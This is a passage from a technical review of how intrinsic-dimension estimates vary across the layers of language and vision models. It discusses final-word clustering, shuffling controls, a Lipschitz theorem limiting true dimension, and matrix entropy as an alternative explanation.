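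### The same k can measure different things at different depths

The rule assumes that texts cluster by final word, and how strongly they do so depends on the layer. Osman and colleagues measured the share of each text's $m - 1$ nearest neighbours that ended in the same noun. This share was close to 1 in early and middle layers in every dataset. It fell in late layers, most in the datasets with many nouns, where it reached 0.2 to 0.4. This is still far above the chance level of about 0.0004 for 2,500 nouns.

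Two other studies support this picture. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, BERT and other models, uses of one word in different senses overlap more than synonyms do at every layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that probes identified words accurately in early layers but less accurately in later ones. The second result is weaker evidence because some of the errors may come from the difficulty of choosing among a very large number of words.

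An ID estimate with a fixed $k$ can therefore measure different things at different layers. In a middle layer, all $k$ neighbours of a text may end in the same word as the text, while in a late layer they may end in many different words. Some of the change in estimated ID between the two layers would then come from the change in neighbours, even if the variation within words and the variation between words each kept the same dimension.

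The dataset between the two groups shows how this can distort a profile. Its profile had the usual peak in the middle layers and a second, sharper peak in the late ones. Osman and colleagues attribute the second peak to the shift from the local to the global regime. Many of the language models in other studies also had a second peak near the end of the network, and the same shift might contribute to it, though no one appears to have tested this.

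The main peak depends much less on the input data. It appeared in both regimes and was fairly stable across scales and datasets. It appears both when all the texts end in the same noun and when they end in thousands of different nouns, so it can't be a by-product of the variety of final words. This is some of the best evidence that the mid-layer peak comes from the model rather than from a particular sample of text.

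### What this means for ordinary text

Osman and colleagues included the same number of texts for each word in a dataset, but in ordinary text a few words are extremely common and most are rare. They did not extend their rule to ordinary text, though the rule can be used to make a rough calculation for it.

Cheng and colleagues often compared the distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours. For a sequence's 64 nearest neighbours all to end in the same word as it does, at least 65 of the 10,000 sequences (0.65 per cent) must end in that word. The word "the" makes up about 5 per cent of English text, so roughly 500 sequences would end in it. Only a few other words and punctuation marks pass the threshold, but together they account for about a third of running text. A word that makes up 0.01 per cent of the corpus would end about one sequence, and its neighbours would all end in something else.

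If the clustering holds, a single published ID estimate combines two quantities. For texts that end in common words, it reflects how one word varies with context, and for the rest it reflects how different words are arranged. The mixture also depends on the estimator. TwoNN uses only two neighbours, so three sequences with the same final word are enough for it to measure variation within that word. On the same corpus, a TwoNN profile therefore reflects more of this variation than a GRIDE profile at a larger scale.

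The most common final words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of". Kawin Ethayarajh found in 2019 that the vectors of these words vary more with context than those of most other words. Texts that end in them may therefore cluster less tightly than texts that end in the nouns used in the experiment. Measuring the same-word share at every layer for an ordinary corpus would show how much this matters, and it requires only the neighbour lists already used to estimate the ID.

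Final words may also contribute to Bookcorpus's low ID. Its lower-case text merges "The" with "the", and its novels may use a narrower vocabulary than Wikipedia or the mixed texts of the Pile. Both would make more texts share the same final word, which would move more of them towards the low-ID regime.

### What shuffling holds fixed

Because Cheng and colleagues shuffled each corpus as a whole, any given word, such as "the", ends about as many shuffled sequences as normal ones. Vocabulary alone therefore can't explain why shuffled text has a lower ID, and the differences in $k$ between the two conditions probably can't either.

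Shuffling may change how strongly the last-token vectors cluster by final word. A model can make little use of a random context, so the last-token vector may depend more on the final word. Shuffled texts would then form tighter same-word clusters and stay in the local regime into deeper layers. This would still result from removing the text's structure, but it would be less interesting than a loss of syntactic and semantic analysis. Comparing same-word shares in normal and shuffled text would help distinguish the two effects.

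Shuffling a whole corpus also puts words from unrelated documents into one sequence, so the sequence no longer has a topic. Lee and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the words within each sentence, which keeps each sentence's length and words. The ID again collapsed to a narrow, low range, while the linear dimension rose. This happened in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, and at several sentence lengths. The ID can therefore fall even when the words in a sequence still share a topic.

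But shuffling also changes the final words. The normal sentences always ended in one of 50 job nouns, with about 200 sentences per noun, whereas a shuffled sentence could end in any of its words. In the 17-word sentences, "the" fills three positions, so it would end about one shuffled sentence in six, while most other words would each end only a dozen or so sentences. In the experiment with nouns, fewer texts per word meant a lower ID within the local regime, so the change in final words may explain part of the collapse. Each control avoids a weakness of the other, and ID fell with both, so it is more likely that the loss of word order and meaning is the main cause.

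The same sentences also show how much the ID can depend on the design of a dataset. When Lee and colleagues tied word slots together, the frequency of each word stayed the same, but the ID fell at every layer of the trained models. By the end of training, the ID for sentences in normal word order was about 25 higher with no tied slots than with slots tied in fours, while for shuffled sentences this gap had largely disappeared.

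They also compressed each dataset with gzip, which produces larger files when the wording is more varied. In seven of nine models, file size had a rank correlation of 0.86 or more with linear dimension, but its correlation with ID was close to zero in most of them. So ID does not rise with every kind of surface variety, although gzip file size doesn't directly measure how many texts share a final word.

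### Input length and sentence type

Baroni and colleagues found that the maximum ID was highest for 100-word passages from Wikipedia. It was lower for 18-word sentences with four clauses, and lower still for sentences of 8 and about 13 words. When they shortened the four-clause sentences to three clauses and then to two, the ID fell each time.

Length is probably not the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues obtained very similar results with sequences of 20 and 128 tokens. Longer constructed sentences also contain more words that can vary, since each additional clause adds a noun and a verb. The variety of final words can't explain the differences among these sentences, because they all end in one of 65 verbs, however many clauses they have. Wikipedia passages can end in any word, so final-word variety could contribute to the differences between them and the constructed sentences.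 The samples of 13-word sentences were also smaller (2,176 instead of 10,000), which Baroni and colleagues think may have lowered their ID.

Sentence type can also change the shape of the profile. "The dog that was barking chased the boy" and "The dog that the boy chased was barking" contain the same words. Sentences like the first had a clear ID peak at the same depth as ordinary text, but sentences like the second did not, possibly because the first kind ends in a noun and the second in a verb, so the last-token vectors belong to different kinds of word. For sentences with ambiguous or clear attachment, the ID tended to fall with depth. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the mixture of final nouns, adverbs and adjectives shaped that curve, rather than the attachment.

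The mid-layer peak therefore appears reliably in general text, and in passages drawn from it, but not in every set of well-formed sentences. A profile measured on sentences from a single template may reflect the template as much as the model.

### Tokens within a single prompt

These language profiles all represent each text by one vector. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) instead treated the tokens of one long text as the point cloud. They took the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts from the Pile and estimated each text's ID at every layer of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT-6.7B. They mainly used GRIDE with the second and fourth neighbours.

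The ID again peaked in the early to middle layers. In the text plotted for OPT, the peak came at around layer 20, as late as in the last-token profiles. This agreement is striking because the two kinds of cloud have little in common. The points in a last-token cloud come from different texts, whereas those in a single-text cloud come from different words of the same text, each with a different amount of text before it.

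Shuffling had the opposite effect when Viswanathan and colleagues cut a text into 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 blocks and rearranged them at random. The more blocks they used, the higher the peak became. Averaged over all 2,244 texts, the fully shuffled versions had a higher ID than the originals, and two other estimators gave the same result. The team also built a last-token cloud from short sequences taken from the same texts, and in that cloud the normal sequences had a more prominent peak than the shuffled ones. The reversal therefore comes from the kind of cloud, not the choice of corpus.

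They explain it by what the points have in common. Tokens in a coherent text share a subject and constrain one another, which keeps the ID of the cloud low, at around 10. Shuffling weakens those links, so the vectors can vary more freely. The final tokens of unrelated texts share much less, and they report that the ID of such clouds is typically around 40. For these clouds, a coherent context gives the model many ways to distinguish the texts, and shuffling removes most of them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

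The reversal weakens the argument that uses shuffled text as evidence for an abstraction phase. Within a single text, scrambled words also produce a peak, and it is higher than the peak for intact text. A high ID therefore does not by itself show that the model has extracted meaning from its input, and the argument applies only to last-token clouds.

The link between ID and prediction also changes sign depending on whether texts or models are compared. Within one model, texts that were harder to predict had a higher ID, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 in OPT. Across models, Cheng and colleagues had found that those with a higher peak tended to predict text better, though that correlation was weak. The two results are compatible, but they show that a "higher ID" can't be interpreted without knowing what the points are.

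Viswanathan and colleagues also replaced between 10 and 100 per cent of the words in Wikipedia texts with random ones, leaving the word order intact. The ID rose when the first 10 per cent of words were replaced and levelled off at about 40 to 60 per cent replacement. They take this as evidence that ID tracks how coherent a text is. However, random replacements probably also reduce the number of repeated words, so each token has fewer copies of itself nearby. Shuffling avoids this problem because it keeps every word.

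Profiles differ enough between texts to be useful for classification. A linear classifier given only the ID at each layer of Llama separated malicious prompts from harmless ones with 90 to 94 per cent accuracy on three datasets. But in one dataset the harmless texts came from the Pile and the malicious prompts from elsewhere, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the source.

The mix of words in a text also matters. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) estimated the ID for each part of speech in 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words. They drew neighbours from all the tokens in a document, but averaged the results over one part of speech at a time. In Llama-3.2-3B, prepositions peaked first, at layer 4. Pronouns, adverbs and determiners (words such as "the" and "this") peaked at layer 9, and all parts of speech had a peak at layer 15.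 In Gemma-2-2B, nouns and adjectives peaked later than the others. The profile of a whole document thus combines several curves, and the position of its peak may depend on which kinds of word the document contains.

Vallisa and colleagues propose that function words expand earlier because their role is to connect other words, and contract once the model has computed the connection. Repetition, which they did not control for, is another possible reason. A document of 1,200 words may contain "the" 60 times and most of its nouns only once or twice, so a determiner can have many copies of itself among its neighbours when a noun has almost none. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) had already reported a similar link using a different measure of dimension, which grew less between the first and last layers for classes that contained more distinct words. Comparing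 word classes with equal numbers of repetitions, as in the matched test of nouns and prepositions, would show whether the differences in peak depth come from grammar or from repetition.

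## Can the dimension of a representation rise with depth at all?

The dimension of a network's full activations, as mathematicians normally define it, cannot rise from one layer to the next in most architectures. Schulte and Rügamer prove this and conclude that rising ID profiles don't track true dimension, even well enough to show which layers have a higher one. The proof is sound, but it concerns vanishingly small neighbourhoods, while every estimate uses neighbourhoods of finite size. It also doesn't cover last-token or mean-pooled vectors, which most transformer profiles are computed from.

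### Pointwise dimension and Lipschitz maps

The theorem concerns the pointwise dimension, which is the limit of $\log \mu(B(x,r)) / \log r$ as the radius $r$ shrinks to zero, where $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the data within distance $r$ of the point $x$. Because $r$ shrinks to zero, the overall size and proportions of the data do not affect the dimension. A ribbon a kilometre long and a millimetre wide has dimension two, since a small enough circle drawn on it looks the same as one drawn on any other flat surface.

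A map $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number $L$ such that, for every pair of points,

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

A Lipschitz map with constant $L$ leaves no two points more than $L$ times as far apart as they were before. Doubling every coordinate, for example, is a Lipschitz map with $L = 2$. The square root is not Lipschitz near zero, because it moves 0.000001 to 0.001, a thousand times as far from zero, and this factor grows without limit for smaller numbers.

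The proof needs more than continuity. The Hilbert curve is a continuous map that takes a line segment through every point of a square, which raises the dimension from one to two. It can do this only because there is no limit on the factor by which it increases the distance between some very close points.

### Why a Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension

The proof compares a small ball around a point with a ball around the place where the map sends that point:

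1. Take the ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$. The map sends everything in it to within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$.
2. The ball of radius $L\rho$ around $f(x)$ therefore holds at least as large a share of the data as the original ball did. If $\nu$ is the distribution after the map, then $\nu(B(f(x), L\rho)) \ge \mu(B(x,\rho))$.
3. Take logarithms and divide by $\log(L\rho)$. This number is negative for small $\rho$, so the inequality reverses:

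$$\frac{\log \nu(B(f(x),L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \le \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log \rho + \log L}$$

4. Let $\rho$ shrink to zero. Then $\log \rho$ falls without limit and the constant $\log L$ stops mattering. The left side becomes the new dimension and the right side the old one, so the new dimension cannot be larger.

The fourth step can require extremely small radii. Suppose the old dimension is 2, the share in a ball is $\rho^2$, and $L$ is 10. The right side of the inequality is 4 when the ball after the map has a radius of 0.1, 3 when the radius is 0.01, and still 2.2 when it is $10^{-10}$. So at the scales of real data, the inequality allows the dimension to appear to rise substantially.

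If we apply the result to each layer in turn, it follows that the dimension can only stay the same or fall with depth. Schulte and Rügamer also give the corresponding result for the Hausdorff dimension, which describes a whole set by how efficiently small pieces can cover it. Both results still hold if the data lie on several separate surfaces of different dimensions. This matters for photographs, because images of different categories may lie on separate surfaces. They still found the early rise when they estimated the ID within single ImageNet categories.

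### Are real networks Lipschitz?

Most parts of a network are Lipschitz, including linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, normalisation and the addition of a block's output to the residual stream. A chain of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz.

Standard attention is an exception. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that no single $L$ works for all possible inputs. If one token's vector is zero, for example, the sensitivity of its output can grow with the variance of the other tokens' vectors, and that variance has no upper limit.

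This exception doesn't explain the rising profiles, because attention is Lipschitz whenever its inputs stay within a fixed distance of the origin. For such inputs, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that $L$ grows no faster than roughly the square root of the sequence length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that a model's possible inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), describes attention as locally Lipschitz, which is sufficient for a definition of dimension based on tiny neighbourhoods.

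Schulte and Rügamer also list operations with sudden jumps, such as selecting the few highest-scoring options. Mixture-of-experts models do this when they send each token to a few of their MLPs. But a mixture-of-experts layer consists of finitely many pieces, each Lipschitz on bounded inputs, and joining them cannot create a higher dimension than that of the highest-dimensional piece.

The theorem therefore conflicts with interpreting the rise in Ansuini and colleagues' image classifiers as a rise in true dimension. Researchers often defend low ID estimates as lower bounds that still rank the layers correctly. Schulte and Rügamer reply that the ranking must be wrong too, since the estimates rise where the true dimension cannot. They call the estimated patterns "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimensions.

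### Text has dimension zero

Their second result goes further: the set of possible vectors at any layer has a Hausdorff dimension of zero. A language model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so the set of possible prompts is countable, meaning one could list them one after another. Each layer assigns one vector to each position in each prompt, so the possible vectors at that layer are also countable, and every countable set has a Hausdorff dimension of zero.

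The pointwise dimension is zero too. Suppose one vector occurs with probability one in a million. Every ball around it, however small, holds at least a millionth of the data. As the ball shrinks, the logarithm of that share stays at or above a fixed value while the logarithm of the radius falls without limit, so the first divided by the second goes to zero.

By this standard, the true ID profile of a language model is flat at zero, whether the points are last-token vectors, averages or single tokens. This is correct, but we can learn little from it about the structure in a realistic sample. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so a sample of 10,000 is far too small to reveal the gaps between them.

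On a smooth surface, the Levina–Bickel estimate converges to the pointwise dimension as the sample grows, provided that $k$ also grows but becomes a vanishing share of the sample. A large enough sample of text, however, would contain the same prompts many times, so the nearest neighbours would be exact copies at distance zero and the formula would break down.

Schulte and Rügamer don't extend the zero result to photographs. A digital photograph also has only finitely many possible values, but they regard this as a side effect of recording continuous light, whereas they regard words as inherently discrete. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that the "true" dimension depends on which ideal object we decide the data represent. Treating text as a sample from a smooth surface, in line with the manifold hypothesis, is a similar idealisation with less justification.

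### A thin strip that becomes a square

The limit also hides changes that matter at the scale of a sample. Suppose 1,000 points lie at random on a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. Successive points along the strip are on average 0.001 apart, ten times its width, so the distances between neighbours depend almost entirely on position along the strip. TwoNN would therefore give an estimate close to 1.

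Multiplying the width by 10,000 is a Lipschitz map with $L = 10{,}000$ that turns the strip into a square. The same 1,000 points now have neighbours in every direction, and TwoNN would give about 2, double its estimate for the strip. The theorem still holds because the strip's true dimension was already two.

With enough data, the estimate for the original strip would also be about 2. With a million points, for example, a typical nearest neighbour would be about 0.000005 away, a twentieth of the strip's width. But when many directions are narrow, the number of points needed quickly becomes impractical. Widening by much less than a factor of 10,000 can also raise the estimate noticeably. In the earlier example of a 50-dimensional cloud, widening 30 narrow directions tenfold raised it from about 18 to 34.

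*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) made the same argument three years before Schulte and Rügamer's paper. If one coordinate is much larger than the rest, a surface can look one-dimensional, and a network that removes this imbalance will appear to raise the dimension. The paper calls such a rise spurious. In its experiments with artificial data, the estimated ID of convolutional networks only fell with depth.

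*Prune and distill* (2022) found a parallel in rat brains. It applied TwoNN to recordings from four successive visual areas, and the ID rose over the first three and fell in the fourth. Earlier work had shown that this pathway discards low-level information such as brightness and contrast, and Ansuini and colleagues attributed the rise in image classifiers to the same process.

These cases support Schulte and Rügamer's main point, because in each one the estimate could rise without any change in the limit. But "not at all indicative" is misleading if it suggests that the estimate contains no information about the layer. In the strip example, the estimate correctly reflects that a second direction has become large enough to affect which points are neighbours.

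### A last-token vector depends on other positions

The theorem requires each layer's cloud to be a function of the cloud before it. This is true of the convolutional classifiers, where each point is the full set of activations for one image. But a last-token vector is only part of a transformer's state. The next layer computes the new vector from the old one and the vectors at all earlier positions, so last-token vectors don't meet the theorem's requirement. No published paper appears to have raised this objection, so it rests only on the argument below.

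If two texts of the same length both end in "the", their last-token vectors are identical before the first attention block and usually different after it. No function can send one point to two places, so no Lipschitz map takes the cloud of last-token vectors before the block to the cloud after it. *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) describes a case in a small Pythia model, where a set of arithmetic prompts ended in only two different words. Their vectors covered almost no range at the embedding layer, because each vector there depends only on the last token.

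A two-token example shows how the true dimension can rise. Let the first position hold the vector $(a, 0)$ and the last position hold $(0, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ vary independently between 0 and 1. An attention block then adds the first position's vector to both positions:

| | First position | Last position | Dimension of the last-token cloud | Dimension of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
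| Before attention | $(a, 0)$ | $(0, b)$ | 1 | 2 |
| After attention | $(2a, 0)$ | $(a, b)$ | 2 | 2 |

The dimension of the whole sequence stays at two, which is consistent with the theorem. The last-token cloud changes from a line to a square, so its true dimension rises from one to two, and the choice of scale cannot account for this rise.

The dimension of an average can also rise, even without attention. Suppose the two positions hold $(a, 0)$ and $(b, 0)$, so their average varies only along a line. If an MLP changes them to $(a, a^2)$ and $(b, b^2)$, the average becomes $\left(\frac{a+b}{2}, \frac{a^2+b^2}{2}\right)$, which varies in two directions. The MLP treats each position separately, but pairs with the same average before the MLP can have different averages after it.

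The theorem still sets an upper limit on the dimension of these vectors, because selecting one position or averaging all of them is a Lipschitz map. The dimension of a last-token or mean-pooled cloud can rise with depth, but never above the dimension of the whole sequence at the input.

Schulte and Rügamer note that a decoder computes each position's vector from that position and all earlier ones, but they don't draw this consequence. Their appendix on attention discusses only whether the inputs are bounded, and they rely on results that treat attention as a map from one whole sequence of vectors to another.

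Schulte and Rügamer's own tests on vision transformers contain a counterexample. For each photograph, they recorded the vector of an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. In a standard vision transformer, this token starts from the same learned vector for every photograph, so its cloud begins as a single point with dimension zero. If photographs come from a continuous surface, as Schulte and Rügamer assume, attention will normally spread that point into a cloud of higher dimension.

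The objection has two limits. First, the zero-dimension result still applies to every vector a model computes from text, so the exact dimension can rise only if we idealise the inputs as continuous. Second, the gradual climb in real profiles doesn't look like a rise in exact dimension. Exact dimension is defined in the limit of vanishing radius, where a faint trace of a variable adds as much as a strong one. If the first attention block brings a little of every earlier token into the last position, the exact dimension could reach its maximum at that block. A climb over the next several layers would then still be an effect of the scale at which dimension is measured.

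The objection also affects a test that Schulte and Rügamer propose for future estimators, which requires that their estimates not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. The test is fair for full activations, given enough data, but a perfectly accurate estimator could fail it on last-token vectors.

### What is left of the word "dimension"?

The theorem also holds for other exact definitions of dimension. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) warns that researchers use "effective dimension" in several unrelated senses. It defines the term as how quickly the number of balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. This is also a limit, and a Lipschitz map cannot raise it.

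One can instead make the scale part of the definition:

$$d_r(x) = \log_2 \frac{\mu(B(x,2r))}{\mu(B(x,r))}$$

The dimension at radius $r$ depends on how much more data a ball holds when its radius doubles from $r$. On the thin strip, doubling a radius of 0.001 roughly doubles the data, which gives a dimension of 1. Away from the strip's edges, doubling a radius of 0.00001 quadruples the data, which gives a dimension of 2. The nearest-neighbour estimators measure approximately this dimension, at a radius set by the sample size and $k$.

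One of the most useful properties of exact dimension is that it stays the same under any map that is Lipschitz in both directions, such as stretching one axis. A finite-scale dimension can change under such a map, because it counts only the directions that are large enough to matter at a given distance, in the units that the network happens to use at that layer.

An estimate can be called a dimension only if it is stable. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, give an example where it isn't. They studied networks that learn addition on a clock face with a prime number of hours. In the exact solution, the network represents the numbers as a finite set of points so symmetric that every point has the same ratio of neighbour distances, which leaves TwoNN with no spread to fit. Adding a little noise produced an estimate, but it grew in inverse proportion to the noise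 over a thirtyfold range. Points from a continuous torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, gave a stable value near 2 under the same treatment. In one trained network, TwoNN returned 68 for vectors with only 64 entries.

A finite set of inputs can therefore make the estimate meaningless, but it doesn't always. That experiment used a small symmetric set of inputs, while the language studies sample from a vast number of possible texts, and their estimates often change little over a range of $k$. This stability is some evidence of structure at that scale, though it doesn't make the value exact.

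So far, the published replies mostly adjust the interpretation without challenging the theorem. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* accepts the theorem and treats the curves of image classifiers as descriptions of geometry. Its results support that caution, since two versions of its estimator that differ only in how they handle the angles between neighbours disagreed by 100 to 214 dimensions at the peak.

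Osman and colleagues cite the theorem without disputing it. They found the middle peak with both small and large neighbourhoods, so they suggest the pattern may repeat at different scales. This suggestion doesn't connect the peak to the exact dimension.

*Structure is in the zoom* avoids the problem by using the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension that Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen adapted for protein models. A Lipschitz map can spread variance more evenly across directions, so the theorem does not limit this measure.

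Other recent work does not address the theorem. Vallisa and colleagues link the expansion of token vectors to the context that attention brings in, the same mechanism that underlies the last-token objection, but they still define ID as the dimension of a manifold. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, are more careful. They estimated a separate ID for each text from its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference texts, and the average ID rose from an early layer to a middle one in all three models they tested. They chose 1,000 neighbours because smaller neighbourhoods gave unstable results, but they acknowledge that a stable estimate isn't necessarily a local one and interpret their values relative to the chosen scale.

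The difference matters most when someone treats the estimate as a literal count of dimensions. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found a rise and fall in networks trained to classify, and conjectured that a peak dimension of 50 could guide how wide to make the layers of a network for the same task. A finite-scale estimate alone can't support that inference, because directions in which the data vary too little to affect the nearest neighbours may still carry information the task needs.

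## If not true dimension, what makes the curve rise and fall?

The ID curve rises when the distances from a text to its nearest neighbours become more equal, and falls when they become less equal. This is most likely because early layers spread the differences between texts over more directions and later layers concentrate them again. That can happen without any change in true dimension, so this explanation doesn't conflict with the theorem that true dimension cannot rise. It is also compatible with an abstraction phase, because a model that computes what distinguishes each text would spread the texts out. But the main evidence for this explanation is that two curves look alike, and some related measures behave quite differently from ID.

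### Five candidate causes

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using last-token vectors. They tracked five properties through the layers, leaving out the last one:

| Property | Change with depth | Can it explain the profile? |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to neighbours | grow, at first by similar amounts for near and far neighbours | yes, but only because ID is calculated from them |
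| Ambient dimension | none (4,096 throughout) | no |
| Average cosine similarity | little (about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral, 0.8 in Pythia) | no |
| Vector length | grows | not alone |
| Matrix entropy | rises early, then falls | possibly |

The first row describes how the estimate changes but doesn't explain why. In the early layers, the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grow by about the same amount as the distances to the 32nd and 64th, so the ratios between these distances shrink towards 1 and the ID rises. In later layers, the farther neighbours move away slightly faster, and the ID falls a little.

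Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average hardly changed, which rules out a general change in angle, such as different contexts pushing the vectors towards right angles. The angles between close neighbours could still have changed, because those pairs are a tiny share of all pairs, and they are the only ones the estimators use.

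### Why longer vectors do not raise the ID

Schulte and Rügamer emphasise vector length most, because it grows in much the same way as the neighbour distances. They think this growth very likely drives the distances, and through them the ID. This account is incomplete, as a small calculation shows. Suppose every text has its first neighbour at a distance of 1 and its second at 1.05. TwoNN then gives $1/\log 1.05$, or about 20.5.

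| Change | New distances | Ratio | Estimated ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 and 1.05 | 1.05 | 20.5 |
| multiply both by 2 | 2 and 2.1 | 1.05 | 20.5 |
| add 1 to both | 2 and 2.05 | 1.025 | 40.5 |

The nearest neighbour ends up twice as far away in the last two rows, but the ID rises only when the distances become more equal. Making every vector longer by the same factor therefore doesn't change the ID. Schulte and Rügamer's own results also count against length as the cause. In the language models, the vectors keep getting longer after the ID has started to fall. In convolutional image classifiers, which have a similar hump, the vectors tend to get shorter with depth.

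A layer can make distances more equal by adding differences in new directions. If these are perpendicular to the existing differences, the squared distances add, by Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose a layer moves both neighbours $\sqrt{3}$ away in such directions. The squared distances go from 1 and 1.1025 to 4 and 4.1025, and the estimate rises from 20.5 to about 79. This is simplified, since a real layer would also change which texts are neighbours.

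Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a language model might do something like this because, to predict the next token, it has to add the context of each prompt to the last-token vector, which separates that prompt from others. Cheng and colleagues say something similar happens at the peak, but this explanation doesn't involve a claim about true dimension. The added context need not be abstract, however. Copying a few earlier words into the last position would also separate the prompts, so we still need probes to learn what kind of information the layers add.

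### Matrix entropy

To calculate matrix entropy, which measures how evenly variance is spread over linear directions, Schulte and Rügamer subtract the average vector, find the variance $\lambda_i$ along each principal direction, and turn the variances into shares that add up to 1:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

For example, take four texts with vectors $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,h)$ and $(0,-h)$. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 8 and those of the second to $2h^2$. With $h = 1$, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions:

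| $h$ | Variance shares | Entropy | Effective directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 and 0.002 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |

Multiplying all four vectors by ten changes none of these values, so entropy, like ID, ignores overall size.

In all three language models, the entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the GRIDE profile. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar match in four convolutional networks and three vision transformers. They propose that published ID curves show how variance spreads over linear directions, and recommend reporting entropy alongside ID.

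This is a reasonable proposal, because widening the narrow directions of a cloud raises both measures. But the resemblance between the smooth curves is only visual and is not mathematically guaranteed. Points spread evenly around a circle and points that fill a disc both have an entropy of 0.69, because their variance is the same in both directions, but their IDs are 1 and 2 respectively. Entropy reflects the whole cloud but not its curvature, while nearest-neighbour estimates depend on small neighbourhoods.

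If the proposal is right, the peak can still mark an abstraction phase, because the probe results and the comparisons of neighbours between layers do not depend on what the ID measures. But we could no longer infer from the height of the peak how many separate features the model computes.

### Where linear measures and ID disagree

The main evidence that ID measures more than linear spread comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that shuffling words lowered the ID but raised the linear dimension. Across the Pythia models, the linear dimension also rose by about 460 for every 1,000 extra entries in the vectors, while the ID rose by only about two.

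During training, the gap in ID between varied and repetitive word combinations shrank sharply for shuffled sentences around step 1,000, when the models' scores on language tests began to climb. The linear dimension showed no such change. Lee and colleagues conclude that ID reflects meaning, while linear dimension reflects surface form.

That division is probably too sharp. The near-zero correlation between ID and gzip file size, their measure of surface variety, came from sentences of one length. When they pooled sentences of different lengths, the correlation rose to between 0.5 and 0.6 in three Pythia models. That is still well below the 0.9 or more for linear dimension, but the rise suggests that surface variety affects ID too.

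These results do not refute Schulte and Rügamer either, because "linear dimension" can mean several things. Suppose one direction holds 90 per cent of the variance and 100 others share the rest equally. Lee and colleagues count the directions needed to cover 99 per cent of the variance, which gives 91. Matrix entropy gives an effective number of 2.2, and the participation ratio (the effective dimension that Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen adapted for proteins) gives 1.2. Many low-variance directions can add a lot to the count but hardly affect the other two measures, so shuffling could raise the count while lowering the entropy.

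Computing matrix entropy across shuffled texts would test this directly. If it falls as the ID does, the linear explanation becomes much stronger, but if it rises, ID must be responding to something else. Lee and colleagues computed the participation ratio but declined to interpret it because it was sometimes lower than the ID. They considered this impossible, since a flat space that contains a surface needs at least as many dimensions as the surface. But the participation ratio is not the dimension of such a space. In their data, a number of directions equal to the participation ratio covered only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

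A few coordinates with unusually large values, called "rogue dimensions", can also distort linear measures. In the middle layers of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, fewer than 50 directions covered 99 per cent of the variance in its representations of shuffled text. Lee and colleagues traced this to rogue dimensions, which made the model an exception to the usual link between linear dimension and surface variety.

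The brain-prediction results are mixed for the linear measures. The 99 per cent count correlates with brain prediction about as strongly as ID does. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* also reports the participation ratio for four language models and one listener. The ratio's correlation with brain prediction was 0.82 to 0.94 in three OPT models but −0.05 in Pythia 6.9B, where the ratio generally rose with depth instead of forming a hump. The linear measures also correlated poorly with performance on semantic probes.

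The Pythia result is a problem for the linear explanation. The participation ratio belongs to the same mathematical family as matrix entropy but gives more weight to the directions with the most variance. Schulte and Rügamer's entropy did form a hump in a Pythia model of the same size, though on different text. Whether linear spread resembles the ID profile may therefore depend on how the directions are weighted, and a convincing explanation should not depend on that choice.

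### Compression within a prompt

Entropy among the tokens of a single text often dips where the ID profile peaks. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, call this measure prompt entropy. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia, it fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models. In BERT, which reads in both directions, entropy stayed high throughout. Among five image models, only AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had a similar dip.

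Skean and colleagues infer that models trained to predict what comes next filter out detail in their middle layers. They also tested each layer's vectors on 32 text tasks, such as classification and clustering. A middle layer nearly always did better than the last one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average. Together, these results seem to support Valeriani and colleagues' view that abstraction comes with compression.

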